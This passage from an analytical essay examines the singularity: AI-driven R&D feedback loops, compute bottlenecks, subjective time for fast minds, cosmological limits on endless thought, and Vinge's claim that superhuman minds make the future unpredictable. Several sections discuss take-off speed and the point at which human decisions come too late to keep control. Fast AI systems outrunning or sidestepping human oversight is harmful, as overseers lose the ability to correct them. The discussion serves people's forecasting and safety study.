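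Thorstad's most general point is that growth that is fast now may not stay fast over many orders of magnitude. He complains that the philosopher David Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion from one observation, that Alan Turing could design far more than an average person could. A single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence that growth would still be fast at the thirtieth doubling.

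Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But a burst that stopped after five doublings might disprove that hypothesis and still compress a good deal of progress into a year or two.

### Whether computing holds back software

AI research requires computers for experiments as well as for running the systems that might replace human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A software explosion could multiply the number of artificial researchers without supplying the chips to test their ideas.

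How much this matters depends on how well researchers and computing can replace each other. Suppose research labour (L) and computing for experiments (E) both start at 1, and L rises to 1,000 while E stays at 1. If either input can replace the other, for example with R = (L + E)/2, where R is the research effort they produce together, R rises about 500-fold. If both are needed, for example with R = 2/(1/L + 1/E), R less than doubles, however large L becomes.

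In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by fitting two models to data from leading AI companies. In one, labour and computing replace each other easily. In the other, which allows for the growing size of the systems on which researchers experiment, each needs the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

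The disagreement depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If experiments must be nearly as large as the systems they aim to improve, faster thinking mostly means more experiments waiting for chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Eth and Davidson accept that many experiments are expensive and that training a new system from scratch takes months. They find possible ways around both problems that could still allow a runaway acceleration. These workarounds suggest that the bottlenecks need not stop the acceleration, but they don't show how much the bottlenecks would delay it.

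Another worry is that better algorithms may help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version, capability equals the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above a level set by the amount of computing adds nothing. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, better algorithms would raise capability only until they reached that level.

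Researchers' incentives may also explain this pattern. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large computers and little reason to look for others. If chips ran short, they might start looking for those other algorithms, and past progress gives little idea of what they would find.

If computing turns out to set the pace, progress would follow the supply of chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, growth of ten orders of magnitude would take 19 years. Money would probably run out first, even though chips get cheaper and a company or country could pay for some of the growth out of the extra income from AI. Spending of half a trillion dollars a year can double only about eight times before it exceeds the present output of the world economy.

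Growth in computing could also stop for political reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Political opposition could stop growth at almost any point, and the stop could be temporary.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already improves itself strongly enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

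(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each of the three factors is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Gaining one point on this index takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent better. With a return to research of 1, that improvement takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

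The best figure found was a 9 per cent rise in engineers' productivity for each point a model's score increased. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

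The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the engineers' own estimates, and technical workers in a survey by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also just one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort. Both points make the feedback weaker than the calculation implies.

The other numbers are less certain than the conclusion suggests, however. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 per cent a point, which is below 9. Whether the feedback was strong enough would then depend on the engineers' estimates, since a twofold gain is about 4 per cent a point and a fourfold gain is 9. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that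 the share of its research computing used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the authors assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The feedback was probably still too weak in 2026, but the gap between 9 and 15 is not strong evidence of that.

Feedback below the threshold can still make progress fast. With 9 per cent a point, the product of the three factors is a little under 0.6. In the model, a product of 0.6 makes long-run growth 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would be with the same outside inputs and no feedback. A product of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Progress can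 be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

The difference between a product below 1 and one above 1 appears when the outside inputs stop growing. Suppose the product is 0.6 and algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when the supply of researchers and chips stops growing. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the next doubling of efficiency takes about 9 months, the one after that nearly a year, and the third about 15 months. Progress would be fading within two years. With a product above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last until some other limit took effect.

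The feedback seems to be getting stronger. In comparisons that Anthropic published, its 2025 Claude models made better decisions about AI research than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But choosing the better of two decisions is easier than running a research programme.

A more direct test is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster, which is about five doublings. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The models started from code that was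 already highly optimised, so the test may understate how useful they would be on a fresh problem, but most problems in a long intelligence explosion would not be fresh.

In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors list several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing, and improvements that help only with AI research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

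### Change after computing stops growing

Even a fixed limit on computing might not end rapid change. A city whose population has not grown for a century can still change its language, religion and form of government. Similarly, a civilisation with a fixed amount of computing could keep producing new science, art and laws as long as its power supply lasted. If "singularity" means very fast change, a cap on computing does not seem to limit how long it could last.

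The best reply is that knowledge produced at a constant rate takes longer and longer to double. Suppose the machines reach their ceiling and then produce the same amount of new knowledge every year. After ten years, the knowledge gained since the ceiling takes another ten years to double, and after a century it takes another century. This reply works only if speed is measured by doubling time. By that measure, the fast period ends soon after computing stops growing, but it never ends if speed is measured by the amount of knowledge added each year.

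This argument also applies only to things that accumulate. Government has no total stock that doubles, and a country could replace its constitution every year indefinitely. A ceiling on computing limits how much thinking can go into each change to institutions or culture, but it doesn't set a date after which those changes must become rarer.

People and institutions may also take longer to adjust than machines take to improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind a rapid acceleration, and that adjusting to new technology might be harder the faster it arrives. If computing power reached its ceiling in year 4, schools and labour markets might still be changing quickly in year 30.

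## Calendar time and the time experienced by fast minds

The halving series adds up to four years on an ordinary calendar, but the designers doing the work are computers that speed up as they go. Each doubling takes two years of their own time, so for them the series is 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which has no finite sum.

| Doublings completed | Calendar time left before the end of year 4 | Time the designers have experienced |
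|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 6.5 weeks | 10 years |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 20 years |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 40 years |
| 50 | 0.1 microseconds | 100 years |

Nearly all of the designers' endless future falls in the last moments of year 4. After a century of their own time, they have about a tenth of a microsecond of calendar time left. Light travels about 34 metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a computer wider than that before the year ended.

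Measuring growth in the designers' subjective time instead of calendar time also changes the shape of the curve. If the designers think at speed V, they experience V years for every calendar year. Hyperbolic growth in calendar time, dV/dt = kV², then becomes exponential growth in subjective time s, dV/ds = kV. Exponential growth in calendar time likewise becomes linear in subjective time.

In the version of the series with a one-week minimum for each doubling and a billionfold ceiling, the fast period lasts about 17 calendar months. A mind that always ran at the highest speed then available would experience about 20 million years in that period, half of them in the final week. Once doublings reach the one-week minimum, each takes twice as much of the mind's experienced time as the one before, so the mind would see progress slowing down while people outside saw the fastest change.

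### What outsiders and insiders would see

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world and asks what they and the people outside it would each notice as computing power grew.

In an *inward* explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. People could at first record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter doubts that they would still associate these measurements with intelligence. He adds that a society short of memory has good reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. This argument applies better to the data inside the computers than to anything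 the insiders might build or say to people.

An *outward* explosion turns more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. People would certainly notice, because they would be competing with the machines for resources. Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, and that they could not do so for long.

If the insiders used the extra computing power to speed up their minds and their virtual surroundings equally, they would notice no change unless they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, an endless future for them would fit into a finite time outside. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by his own watch, but a distant observer never sees him cross the edge.

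The insiders could instead use the extra power to add more minds. No individual would then think faster, but the larger society might produce more inventions per calendar year. Hutter also expects some minds to run faster than others, so members of the society would not all experience time at the same rate, and social progress would seem slower to the faster minds.

Hutter's uniform speed-up requires an almost sealed-off world. The designers in the halving series need someone to build their hardware, and a mind running a million times faster than a person would experience a three-month wait for new chips as 250,000 years. Unless factories sped up as much as minds did, the insiders would notice the acceleration as longer and longer waits.

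### Speed and intelligence

The halving series describes what Hutter calls a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources. An intelligence explosion also requires the minds to become more capable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats Toby Walsh's objection that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. Hutter likewise says that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

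But speed and intelligence are hard to separate completely. If a mind speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each thing it observes, so it should make better decisions. It also receives less new information per hour of thought, which may limit the improvement. A chess program with more time can search further ahead and play better, but a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can only play faster.

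Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure has a maximum, reached by a theoretical agent called AIXI that no real computer can run. If people were already near that maximum, they could follow a recording of the insiders by playing it slowly enough. Hutter doubts that people are that close but cannot rule it out. Slow playback could help to tell the two explosions apart, because it would make a merely faster society understandable but might not help with one that was far more intelligent.

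### Endless thought before the end of the universe

No ordinary computer could keep speeding up as the halving series requires. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2007) proposes a more extreme setting for endless thought, a universe that stops expanding and collapses to a final state he calls the *Omega Point*. He argues that gravitational energy is negative and falls without limit as the universe shrinks, so the energy available to life must rise without limit to keep the universe's total energy at zero.

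Life would also have to steer the collapse so that no region ever lost contact with another. Light could then circle the universe infinitely many times before the end. Tipler measures time by the number of experiences life has, and calls this "experiential time". By this measure the future is infinite, although an ordinary clock would show a finite time.

Freeman Dyson, also a physicist, had already considered and rejected this idea in *Time Without End* (Dyson 1979). He assumed that a suitably adapted creature thinks at a rate proportional to its temperature, T, and uses energy at a rate proportional to T². In a simple collapsing universe, the background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3), where τ is the time left. A creature that stayed near that temperature would have only finitely many thoughts but would need infinite energy, because the integral of τ^(−2/3) down to zero is finite and that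 of τ^(−4/3) is not. If its temperature rose as 1/τ, it could have infinitely many thoughts but would still need infinite energy. Dyson concluded that infinite subjective time could not fit into a finite universe. Tipler avoids this conclusion only if life can draw unlimited energy from the collapse.

Memory is also disputed. Ellis and Coule argue that the amount of information the universe can hold falls to zero as its size does. In *Genesis*, Tipler replies that they misapply this limit, because their argument implies that the universe would break the second law of thermodynamics long before the end.

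A more basic problem is that the universe may never collapse. Astronomers reported in 1998 that its expansion is accelerating, and Tipler accepts that his theory is false if the acceleration continues forever. He suggests that our descendants could stop the acceleration by turning matter into energy. This would have to happen everywhere, and the main reason he gives for believing in other civilisations is that his theory needs them to do it in regions our descendants could never reach.

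Recent measurements give little support to Tipler's proposal. The survey instrument DESI has found signs that dark energy, whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion, is changing over time. According to *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025), the evidence is between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the data used, below the five physicists usually want for a discovery. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls an eventual collapse a remote possibility. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) finds that the universe expands forever in both the standard model and the rival one with changing dark energy. The universe could collapse if the density of dark energy became sufficiently negative, a case discussed in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026), but that collapse would not necessarily end in an Omega Point.

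### Endless thought on a finite supply of energy

Dyson preferred a universe that expands forever. Life there could save energy by cooling down, because halving its temperature halves the speed of thought but cuts energy use to a quarter. But it could not simply keep cooling, because at low temperatures it would produce waste heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson proposed that life hibernate, thinking for a shrinking fraction of the time and continuing to radiate heat while it slept.

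If both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall as t^(−p), the number of thoughts is the integral of t^(−2p), and the energy used is the integral of t^(−3p). If p is between ⅓ and ½, the first integral is infinite and the second is finite. Dyson took p = ⅜ and found that a society as complex as present-day humanity could go on forever and use, in total, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

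Such a society's experience would be endless but would accumulate very slowly. By the time the universe was 10,000 times its present age, the society would have experienced only about 36 times the present age of the universe, measured at the speed of human thought. With p = 1 it would cool too quickly, and all of its future experience would total only the present age of the universe. Endless calendar time can therefore contain a finite amount of thought, the reverse of the halving series.

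Dyson's scheme fails if dark energy is constant. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that such a universe is filled with faint radiation at a temperature that never falls. Life cannot cool below that temperature without using energy for refrigeration. At that temperature, every further thought uses the same amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only finitely many thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson later accepted that his scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

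Dyson's proposal could still work if dark energy fades. Freese and Kinney show in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that the minimum temperature then falls, in many models fast enough for Dyson's purposes. The changing dark energy suggested by DESI would therefore help Dyson's proposal more than Tipler's. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* compares the standard model with one in which matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years and the expansion rate resumes its fall towards zero.

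Krauss and Starkman's other objections apply even without constant dark energy. The alarm clocks that end each hibernation need power and would eventually break. A civilisation can also gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite. It must either use energy to erase old information and make room for new, or repeat itself. They argue that a finite system eventually runs out of lower energy states and can compute no further.

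Freese and Kinney reply that new low-energy states keep appearing if the observable region of the universe keeps growing, though they call this argument speculative. They accept the point about memory, at least while the expansion is accelerating, and conclude that life might last forever, though no individual could. Even Krauss and Starkman think there could be enough energy for life with metabolisms like ours to last more than 10⁵⁰ years, so these objections hardly affect how long a burst of technological change could last.

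### Slower people and institutions

A difference in speed can matter even if minds run less than a million times faster than ours. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) considers what happens when computers speed up and people do not. One danger is that a process finishes before anyone can understand it and respond. Another is that each part of a system behaves as intended, but fast interactions between the parts produce a result nobody wanted.

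Financial markets already have both problems. Automated trades took seconds at the turn of the century and milliseconds by 2010. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war, which had happened 40 years earlier. Checking the message would have taken too long, and once the price had moved, traders could no longer sensibly act on the truth alone. Automatic circuit-breakers can halt trading, but only for the kinds of trouble that someone described in advance.

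A third danger is that parts of society fall out of sync. Sandberg compares this to an empire in which a province can prepare its defences before the capital's army arrives. Empires usually respond by letting local governors act on their own, but this also makes it easier for the governors to break away. Fast systems also have a reason to avoid people, because the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation. If a person took one second to answer, a mind running a million times faster would experience a wait of more than eleven days.

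Societies normally rely on some slow layers. Constitutions change more slowly than laws, and laws more slowly than policies or fashions, so each layer can steer the faster ones. Sandberg thinks this control can fail if the fast layers speed up too much. Officials can automate routine decisions, but people still need time to work out what a new situation means and what they want to do about it. His example is nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only 5 between Islamabad and Delhi. Faster computers could help detect a launch, but would not give the two governments more time to talk.

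### Which clock to use

A government needs to know in calendar time how long it must cope with the fast period, because its elections, budgets and building projects run on the calendar. If the period lasts four years, the government must cope for four years, even if the machines experience them as endless.

Subjective time is more useful than calendar time for estimating how much the machines might do in a given period. A six-month pause in building new hardware would give officials six months to think, but if the existing machines kept running a million times faster than people, each would experience half a million years. That figure is an upper limit on useful working time, since the machines might spend much of it waiting for experiments, or might run out of new things to learn.

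Whether people can keep control depends on how long events take compared with how long people need to decide. Sandberg notes that Bostrom classifies AI take-offs by this comparison. In a slow take-off, society has time for considered decisions. In a fast one, human decisions come too late to matter. In between, there may be time only for actions planned beforehand. The same two-year transition could be slow for a company that can change its plans in a week and fast for a parliament that needs three years to pass a law.

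## Whether the future becomes unpredictable, and for how long

A parliament that has time to pass a law still needs some idea of what the law would lead to. Vinge thought people could no longer form one once superhuman machines existed, because minds greater than theirs would be causing the change. Speed alone would not make the future unpredictable, since fast change may be regular. The halving series, for example, is as easy to calculate as compound interest.

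Vinge does not number his steps in the 1993 essay, but they can be reconstructed like this:

1. People will create minds greater than their own.
2. Those minds will then drive progress, and with it the course of events.
3. To forecast the course of events, one needs a model of whatever drives it.
4. People cannot model minds much greater than their own.
5. People's models of the future therefore fail from the time when such minds take over.

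Vinge supports the fourth step by comparing people with animals. An animal species adapts mostly by natural selection, which tests a new trait by whether the animals that have it survive. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such tests faster still, and to outpace us by as much as we outpace animals. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

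The comparison holds only if the superhuman mind differs from a human one in more than speed. Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and someone who knew people well could in principle work out what it would do, given enough time. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge imagined such minds copying and merging parts of themselves, and growing or shrinking to fit the problem. But this is a forecast about the world after the singularity, when forecasts should fail, so he can hardly have meant that people could know nothing about it.

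Vinge also offered some evidence that science-fiction writers were already running into the problem. They had once been able to set their strangest futures millions of years away, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", close enough to obstruct even stories about empires within the solar system. This is weak evidence, because a forecast may be useful even if it predicts only one fact, without the convincing detail that a novelist's world needs.

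People often compare Vinge's wall to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that no light can cross from inside. Both hide what is inside from an observer outside, but nothing ever comes back across an event horizon, whereas people who want to know what the world is like after the machines arrive may only have to wait. In 1998 Vinge gave a milder explanation of his metaphor. He had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity, where it marks the point at which a simple model stops working and a more complicated one must replace it. If a more complicated model exists, somebody may eventually find it.

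### Unpredictable to whom

"The future is unpredictable" can mean that we cannot foresee it now, that the people living through it cannot see ahead, or that nobody at all can.

Suppose superhuman machines arrive in 2040, and nobody in 2026 can tell what the world will be like in 2060. This kind of ignorance has no end date. Later generations may know more, but they can't change what anyone could have known in 2026, just as the invention of the telephone didn't change the fact that the Romans had failed to foresee it.

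People living through the change may also be unable to predict what comes next, but this could be temporary. A generation whose five-year forecasts had all been wrong might find that it can forecast again. How soon this happens may depend on whether people make themselves smarter. According to Orban's interview, when Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel in 1982, Moravec told him that the transition would be smooth and clear to those taking part in it, and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge conceded that his claim about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

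The claim that nobody could see ahead is very strong, because it includes the machines. Vinge's argument doesn't support it, since his argument is about lesser minds trying to model greater ones, and the machines would be modelling their equals. A narrow version of the claim can be proved. If a machine is given every forecast of its next action and always does the opposite, none of those forecasts can be right. But a very simple program could do that today, and the proof covers one decision rather than the future of the world.

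### What the critics of 1998 thought they could foresee

The commentators Hanson brought together in 1998 objected most often to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most people who had disagreed with Vinge in conversation doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He considered it a separate claim, and doubted it would be true even if progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived. He also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no action now has foreseeable effects then.

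He gave some examples of what could be foreseen. A superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, we could predict some of their behaviour using economic reasoning. The makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, so we could try to foresee how it would use its power by finding out what its makers will want.

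These forecasts are not equally secure. The one about space doesn't require knowing how the spacecraft would work, and many different goals would be easier to reach with more matter and energy. It could still fail if the machines' goals needed little of either. We might use economic reasoning to predict that a machine won't sell computing time at a loss, but we would still know little about what kind of society it would live in. The forecast based on the makers' values is the least secure. Bostrom himself said that it assumes nobody makes a serious mistake, and developers who train their systems, rather than writing out the goals line by line, have many chances to make one.

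Bostrom developed the last example into what he called the *track hypothesis*. Its premise is that only a fairly small number of values are likely to be held by the people with the most influence when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an end state, the arrangement of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. Once events are on the track to one of these end states, they approach it inexorably and stop there. If the prevailing value is pleasure, for instance, the reachable part of the universe gradually fills with whatever structures produce the most pleasure.

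If the hypothesis is true, the unpredictable period may have an end. We might be able to list the possible end states even if we could predict nothing about the struggle over which value wins or the engineering that follows. If five values were equally likely to win, a forecaster today could give each end state a probability of 20 per cent. Someone living just after one value had won could predict the end state with near certainty. The unpredictable period would therefore end when one value won, perhaps long before the world reached its end state.

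Bostrom added that knowing the winning value might not be enough to predict the future. If the value were pleasure, for example, it could be very hard to calculate which physical structures produce the most of it, and harder still to imagine what living in such a world would be like. The hypothesis also requires a value that some arrangement of the world would satisfy best. A civilisation would have no final state if it prized novelty or its members' freedom to change their minds, or if several groups with different values kept renegotiating a compromise.

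Hanson's commentary criticised the goldfish comparison. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all. People have a general ability to use language and reason about abstract things, and they already have sciences of mind, so Hanson saw little reason to think that new concepts of mind could not be explained to them. Groups also manage systems too complex for any one member. He expected our view of the future to fade "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than end at the wall Vinge described. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises a related assumption, that AI systems can be ranked as narrow, general and superintelligent. If abilities don't fall on a single scale, "as far above us as we are above goldfish" has no clear meaning.

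Hanson's argument works for understanding, but a forecast has to come before the event. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found, but it may take her a week. One participant in a LessWrong discussion that DragonGod began said he had no idea whether an AI could think a thought that no human could understand in a billion years, and that the answer made no practical difference. It makes no difference to forecasting either, because people who need fifty years to understand a plan that the machines carry out in one will understand it too late to predict its results.

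Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument by email. Finney argued that people might predict the few things about superhuman minds that mattered to them, even if they understood little else. He compared people to insects, which probably understand nothing but whose instincts amount to a rough model of the world that includes people. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from people.

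But evolution fitted insects' instincts to large animals over a very long time, as the insects with the wrong instincts died. A butterfly has no instinct that helps it avoid something as new as a windscreen. Finney's comparison therefore better supports the idea that people would learn to predict the machines after living beside them for a while than the idea that they could do so at the start.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a future is predictable to some extent if we have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, people couldn't be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but they could give it a very high probability. We can also rule some things out. A superintelligence very probably couldn't send signals faster than light, because that would make it possible to send messages into the past. In 1982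 physicists proved from facts known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and there are mathematical problems that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently. Nielsen was less hopeful about predicting social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast.

His standard is too easy to meet if we want to know how long unpredictability lasts. Someone who can rule out messages to the past always has some foresight, so by this standard an unpredictable period never starts. The standard has to concern questions that people need answered, such as who will govern them.

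Nielsen and the philosopher Max More also doubted that superhuman minds would take over the whole course of events. Nielsen observed that people and bacteria both have good claims to dominate the Earth, because they mostly need different things from it. People would be as predictable as before in any part of life that the machines left alone. More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so the old rules would still apply for years. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he is right, ordinary economic forecasting would keep working for some time after the machines arrived. Vinge, replying to a related point from the novelist and physicist Gregory Benford, thought that the machines would soon have their own infrastructure.

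Vinge conceded a good deal on unknowability. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured a strong form of the claim, but he defended a mild one, that progress would be harder to understand than before. He had also come to find a more modest kind of superhuman mind plausible, with extraordinary intuition but a self-aware part not much deeper than a person's. And if the transition was slow, he wrote, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", which makes sense only if the speculation can sometimes be right.

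In the emails of Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Vinge's singularity now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. This is a much milder claim than saying that people cannot foresee what lies beyond the singularity. It compares one period with another, so it could stop being true if progress later slowed enough for people to follow it.

### Knowing who will win

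People can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess game played by the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky can't predict the moves, but he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and that Kasparov is good at it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city knows where the car will end up without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction.

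The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because Yampolskiy is talking about individual actions (the turns) and Yudkowsky is talking about the outcome (the airport). Vinge's third step, that forecasting events requires a model of the minds behind them, is therefore only partly right, since a model of their aims may be enough to forecast the outcome.

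How far this applies depends on how much the future resembles a chess game. The rules of chess fix what each player wants, but nobody has written down the aims of future superhuman machines. Chess also has only three possible results, whereas a superintelligence might get what it wanted in a form that no one had thought to list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates a related problem with the example of air conditioning. People in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house could have understood running river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

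Forecasting a win also requires a large gap in strength. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 400 points above the opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Players with equal ratings can each expect 50 per cent, however strong they both are. Yudkowsky's point therefore applies well to a single superintelligence opposed by people, but badly to several superintelligences competing against one another.

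A correct forecast of the result may not be the forecast people need. The visitor knows that he will reach the airport, but a resident crossing the road wants to know which streets the car will take. Similarly, someone who was sure that the machines would eventually achieve their aims might still not know what would happen to people in the next ten years, or whether the process would take ten years or a hundred.

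### Horizons without superintelligence

Forecasts also fail for reasons unconnected with greater minds. One of these is chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the present is off by δ, the forecast for time t is off by about δ·e^(λt), where λ is a constant that depends on the system. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ that the forecaster can't tolerate. The horizon is therefore

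T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

The logarithm makes the forecast horizon very hard to extend. Suppose errors double every two days, and the first measurement is a thousand times more accurate than the forecast has to be. The error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold, so the forecast is good for about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times better would extend that to 40 days, and measurements a million times better to 60.

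The same arithmetic would limit the forecasts of superhuman machines. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence, who argues that there is normally a time beyond which extra computing power doesn't help a forecaster, because uncertainty dominates. Chaos thus gives some support to the claim that nobody at all can predict the future, but only for details and only beyond a certain time. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on a given day next year can still say that July will be warmer than January. This limit has always existed, so it can't by itself define a singularity.

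How far ahead people can forecast technology might change. If the errors in a forecast grow with each round of improvement rather than with each year, forecasters can predict a fixed number of rounds ahead. If they can predict ten doublings ahead, their range is 20 years when a doubling takes two years, and ten weeks when it takes a week. The range could shrink this way even without minds beyond our comprehension, and it would return to 20 years if doublings slowed to one every two years again.

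### Whether foresight comes back

Once technology levels off, one large source of surprise is gone, because nothing important is left to invent. People would know what machines can do, and engineers would know the limits they had reached. If one of Bostrom's tracks had also prevailed, people would know where civilization was heading. They could then forecast a century ahead more easily than they can now.

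Even if capabilities stopped improving, it would still be hard to predict who will fight whom, what people and machines will come to want, and many accidents. Technology changed slowly in medieval Europe, yet nobody there could have known which dynasty would rule a country in a hundred years or where the next heresy would start. A plateau might even make the outcomes of conflicts harder to predict. While technology is advancing quickly, the leader may have an advantage equivalent to a 400-point gap in chess ratings, which is enough for the stronger player to win most games. Once all sides have reached the same technological limit, none has that advantage, and the result may depend on luck.

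Research on economic forecasting also suggests that foresight depends on more than the level a society has reached. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a method that plots each country by its income per head and its "fitness", a measure of how varied and advanced its industries are. To forecast a country's path, researchers look at what happened to countries that were once near the same point. The method works in regions of the plot called laminar, where those countries moved in similar ways, but not in chaotic regions, where their paths diverged.

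A world that had just levelled off could be in either kind of region. Forecasters would also have no earlier cases to consult, since no civilisation we know of has been there before. They would have to wait until enough had happened on the plateau to learn from. To learn how disputes between superhuman machines usually end, for example, they would need to see a fair number of them. Prediction could therefore remain difficult for decades after the fast period ended.

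I would expect foresight about technology to return first, since a ceiling directly limits what can be invented. I would expect foresight about politics to return late, or only to the modest extent that we have it today. Foresight may also not return to all observers at once, since the machines could be forecasting one another quite well while people still found them as baffling as they did at the start.

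### A horizon that moves away

Some people object that nobody will ever reach the point where foresight fails. In the emails of Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity is only the horizon of a given person's view of the future, and that it recedes as people approach it because they become more capable and see further. "It will NEVER be reached," he wrote. He added that the civilisation growing up around the internet was already incomprehensible to some people alive in 1998. Alexander Chislenko preferred the name "Concept Horizon" for similar reasons, and thought that the development of civilisation had already become unpredictable to most people.

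Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the more accurate term for what a person who became greater than human would see. He kept "singularity" partly because a horizon suggests that the same person travels towards it throughout. The change from embryo to child is so large that it seems wrong to call the child an enhanced embryo. If people changed that much on the way, there might be no single person who had seen the horizon recede the whole time.

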